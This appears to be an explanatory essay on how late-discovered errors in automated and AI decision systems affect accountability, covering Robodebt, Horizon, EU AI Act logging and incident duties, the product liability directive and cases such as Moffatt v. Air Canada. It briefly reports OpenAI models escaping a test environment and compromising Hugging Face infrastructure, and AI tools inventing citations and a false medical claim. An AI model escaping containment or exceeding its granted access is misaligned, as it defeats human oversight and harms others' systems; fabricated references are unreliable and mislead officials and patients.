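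The people accused by MiDAS and Robodebt were in a similar position, because they had to disprove a machine's conclusion. A Robodebt recipient might have needed payslips from as far back as 2010, the start of the first year under review. Recipients who no longer had their payslips could not rebut the inference, and the department treated the debt as established, even though a missing payslip is not evidence that someone under-reported their income.

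Outside experts can find errors in published work. In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the Australian government on a computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book that a colleague of his had never written. It also contained an invented quotation from a court ruling on Robodebt. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a GPT-4o model, and refunded part of its fee. The errors lasted only about three months because the report was public and one of its readers knew the field. If the government had kept the report internal, officials might have relied on the false references for years.

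People can sometimes recognise an error about themselves at once, if they ever see it. The AI Incident Database lists an Australian news report from August 2026 about a patient whose doctor used an AI program to transcribe an appointment. The program added a false claim that she was taking illegal drugs. She knew it was false, but another doctor reading her record would have no reason to doubt it. The case rests on that report, with no official finding so far.

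### What carries over to AI

The error rates of the older systems do not show how often a language model is wrong, and their faults were of a different kind. Anyone who read a plain description of Robodebt's method could see why it would fail for people with irregular work. Nobody can find the flaw in a learned model like the sepsis predictor by reading its rule, so exposing that model's flaw took thousands of patient records with known outcomes. Using each person's actual fortnightly income instead of an average would have corrected Robodebt's calculation for everyone, whereas retraining a model can remove some errors and introduce others.

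Horizon is a closer match in one respect, because many of its faults appeared only under particular conditions, such as a dropped connection. A postmaster who repeated a transaction might therefore see it work correctly. Likewise, if a language model is rerun on the same decision and the error doesn't recur, the person who complained can seem mistaken.

The organisations' behaviour is more directly relevant to AI, because it did not depend on how the software worked. They treated a computer's figure as proof, asked the person harmed to explain it, and handled each objection as an isolated case. An insurer could treat an AI assistant's decision the same way. Generative AI may also make such a decision harder to challenge. Horizon produced a shortfall without explaining it, which was itself a reason for doubt, whereas the insurer's assistant gave a convincing explanation for its refusal. A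 clerk who followed the Post Office's example would have seen no failed step in the log and told the customer that the system was working.

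## How late discovery affects legal responsibility

A customer who gets that answer can still take the insurer to court, but the delay has already weakened the case. After seven months, the insurer may have deleted its logs, and the provider may have withdrawn the model that refused the claim. If damp has spread since the refusal, the insurer can also blame the age of the pipes or the customer's failure to dry the floor. Legal time limits may also have started, and some run even while nobody knows an error exists.

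In US federal courts, a company has to preserve electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. A crash or a complaint gives it a reason to expect one, but a silent failure usually doesn't, so deleting the logs before anyone found the error may have been lawful.

### Six months of logs

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score credit or rank emergency calls. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute notes that the period must also suit the system's intended use, so some deployers will have to keep logs for longer.

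Six months is long enough for many of the failures in the incident studies, including the outdated banking guidance that went unnoticed for 120 days. It is slightly too short for the water-damage claim and far too short for some of Horizon's bugs.

When a fault keeps recurring, the organisation will still have recent logs when it finds out. Those logs can show how the fault works, but they won't cover everyone it harmed. Suppose the insurer makes 20 wrong decisions a day for two years before anyone notices. Six months of logs would cover only about 3,650 of the roughly 14,600 wrong decisions. For the rest, staff would have the refusals in the customers' files but no record of which policy the assistant had read.

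The AI Act may not require the insurer to keep logs. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the handling of household claims.

### Which duties apply now

As of early December 2026, the logging duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them on 27 July, six days before most of them were due to take effect.

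| Duty | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and log retention for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and log retention for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

It is unclear whether any provider has to report incidents today under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists monitoring and incident reporting as in force since 2 August, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

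The amendments also exempt many older systems. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit before the new date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private employer could therefore use a hiring program from 2027 unchanged for years, with no duty under the Act to log its decisions.

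Monitoring after sale means that the provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs throughout its life. Under the amendments, the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027, instead of the compulsory template it was going to set.

### Reports that depend on noticing

A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets an outer limit of 15 days, which falls to 10 if someone has died and to 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Each period starts on the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider can therefore meet the deadline even if a fault stays hidden for three years after the harm, and a provider that rarely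 audits its system will rarely find incidents it has to report.

After an incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This rule protects evidence only once the incident is discovered, and by then routine updates may already have replaced the faulty version.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly", as quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins reads the draft as requiring a report even when the link is indirect, and gives an incorrect medical analysis as an example. On that reading, a provider could not avoid reporting just because a doctor made the final decision. The duty to report passes to the deployer if it cannot reach the provider, for instance because it gets no answer within 24 hours,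 according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft assumes one system and one occurrence, and so misses harm that accumulates across several systems or occurrences. A silent fault that overcharges 1,200 customers by a few dollars each might never produce a single incident serious enough to report.

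Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and OpenAI informed the office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that the duty covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

### Suing over defective software

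Reporting a failure to authorities does not compensate the people it harmed. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Products that reached the market before then stay under the 1985 rules.

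Member states must put the directive into national law by the same day, and a claimant generally cannot enforce it against a private company until they do. In June, only Hungary had adopted a law and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that it had published no draft by 4 December. The UK is further behind. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products and is expected to publish its final report in late 2027.

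The directive covers losses from death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers property damage and data loss, unless the property or data is for professional use. Financial losses count only if they result from one of these, so a wrong premium or a refused payment does not qualify on its own. If a product covered by the directive worked like Robodebt, its victims could not use the directive to recover money they had paid but did not owe, though they might have a claim for a diagnosed psychological illness. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in ordinary liability rules, but the Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). National law therefore still governs losses that the existing directive does not cover.

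**Proof.** The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That would often be impossible for someone without access to the software, so the directive offers several kinds of help, all of which the defendant can rebut:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
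- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If the case is excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

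A silent failure will rarely count as an obvious malfunction, so the claimant will depend mainly on disclosure. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant still has. A company that lawfully deleted its logs after six months can argue that it has withheld nothing. The claimant could then turn to the rule on excessive difficulty, but would still have to show, without what may have been the best evidence, that a defect was likely. Deleting logs is also risky for the company, which may need them to rebut a presumption.

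**Defences.** A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is objective, so the defence should cover what Bajaj calls structural blindness but not incidental blindness, such as when a company never ran an available check.

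**Time limits.** The claimant has three years to sue, starting on the day when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. There is also a cut-off ten years after the product went on the market, whatever the claimant knew. The last day to sue is therefore the earlier of

(date of awareness + 3 years) and (date of market launch + 10 years).

The cut-off extends to 25 years if the claimant could not sue in time because an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product.

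### Discovery and repose in the United States

Many US states also have a discovery rule, under which the time limit starts when the injured person knew, or reasonably should have known, of the injury and its cause. The Supreme Court took this approach in *United States v. Kubrick* (1979), where a veteran had lost hearing after antibiotic treatment. It held that the two-year limit began when he knew the cause, even though he did not yet know the treatment had been negligent. The EU directive is more generous to claimants because the time limit does not start until they also have reason to know of the defect. A patient may know for years that a program advised the doctor before learning the advice was wrong.

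A statute of repose sets a final deadline for suing that runs from the defendant's act, such as a sale, so it can bar a claim before anyone discovers the harm. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), the company had sold a contaminated site in North Carolina in 1987, and people living there learned of the contamination in 2009. They sued in 2011, but the Supreme Court held that federal environmental law did not override the state's ten-year statute of repose. The length of the period varies by state, and some states have no statute of repose for products.

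Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, eight times the EU minimum. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault.

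### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An airline had already tried a similar argument in Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, though it linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within days, but Air Canada refused the discount.

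Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument in February 2024. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The customer, Moffatt, received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

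The decision does not bind other courts. The evidence was also unusually good, because Moffatt had kept a screenshot and discovered the error within about a week. A customer who discovered it two years later, with no screenshot, would have needed the airline's logs to prove what the chatbot had said.

Later US rulings concern the companies that make the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California decided in July 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, a supplier of screening software, as an agent of the employers that used it. The ruling was preliminary and did not find that Workday had discriminated. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled as it did partly because OpenAI had warned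 users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. This was a defamation case, so it gives little guidance on errors that people do believe and act on.

### One late discovery, four positions

The water-damage claim falls largely outside these European rules, so a different hypothetical case better shows how they work together. An ambulance service in the EU uses a program to rank emergency calls. A patient describes a stroke in unusual words, the program ranks the call as minor, and the dispatcher accepts the ranking. The ambulance arrives late, and the patient is permanently disabled.

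| Date | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2028 | The developer puts the program on the market | The ten-year cut-off starts |
| 1 March 2029 | The dispatcher accepts the wrong ranking | The six-month minimum for this call's log starts |
| 1 September 2029 | Nobody has noticed the error | The log may lawfully disappear, unless the program's purpose or another law requires longer |
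| 1 June 2030 | The developer replaces the model | None, because nobody knows of an incident |
| 1 March 2032 | An audit of old calls reveals the fault | The 15 days for an incident report start |
| 1 June 2032 | The patient learns of the fault and the developer's name | The three-year limit starts |
| 1 June 2035 | | Last day to sue the developer under the directive |

If the audit had taken place in March 2038, the ten-year cut-off would have passed. The extension to 25 years would not have applied, because the injury was obvious from the first day and only its cause was hidden. In a US state with a two-year limit and no discovery rule, the claim would have expired in March 2031, a year before the actual audit.

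The **developer** is the easiest party to sue under the directive. Even without the log of this call, the audit can provide good evidence of a defect by showing that the program often ranked strokes too low. It also weakens any argument that the defect was undiscoverable, since the auditors only had to compare old calls with hospital diagnoses. Under the directive, neither the dispatcher's mistake nor a disclaimer in the developer's contract with the ambulance service reduces what the developer owes the patient.

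The **ambulance service** is the manufacturer only if it developed the program or substantially modified it. Otherwise, the patient would have to sue it under national law, probably for negligence, and could ask why it took three years to compare its calls with hospital records. By then the service may have no record of what it knew in 2029.

The dispatcher may have relied on the program reasonably, depending on what the screen showed and how much time there was to question it. The deleted log might have recorded both. Employers are usually liable for their employees' mistakes at work, but the dispatcher could still be disciplined with no evidence beyond a recorded approval.

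The patient has to show that a faster ambulance would have limited the disability. Hospital records will help, but witnesses will be recalling events from three years earlier. If the patient was partly at fault, the compensation may be lower.

### The case for stricter duties, and against them

The six-month minimum for keeping records is short compared with the ten years in which someone can sue. Keeping the basic records for longer would take little storage, since ten years of the insurer's basic records would take up only about 75 gigabytes.

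Most of the cost comes from changing existing systems and proving that they comply. The European Union justified its postponement partly on these grounds, because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. That is a reasonable argument for a later start, but not for a retention period of only six months.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because ten years of recorded emergency calls would contain details of illnesses, family violence and suicide attempts, and a leak could harm people who never had a complaint about the software. The ambulance service could keep each call's ranking, the program's version and the approval for ten years and delete the recordings sooner. An investigator could then find every call that the faulty version had ranked, but could not check what each caller had said.

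Longer retention would help only if somebody examined the records. A duty to audit a sample of decisions regularly would address this, and so would a duty to tell the people affected as well as the authorities. Under the directive, notice has one advantage for the company, which is that it starts the three-year limit. In the ambulance case, telling the patient in June 2032 ends the developer's exposure in June 2035 instead of February 2038. The best argument for making notice compulsory is that a company following its own financial interest may well stay silent anyway, because a patient who never hears about the fault will probably never sue.

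More detailed logs could also make it easier to blame the last person who approved a decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A named, timestamped approval is easy to find, whereas a flaw in a model may take thousands of cases to establish. Yet wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, so approving one is weak evidence that a reviewer was careless. If a reviewer's approval protected the developer, developers would have a reason to add reviewers who could not realistically catch errors. The EU directive removes that incentive for injuries, but it does not cover purely financial losses such as the insurer's wrong refusal.
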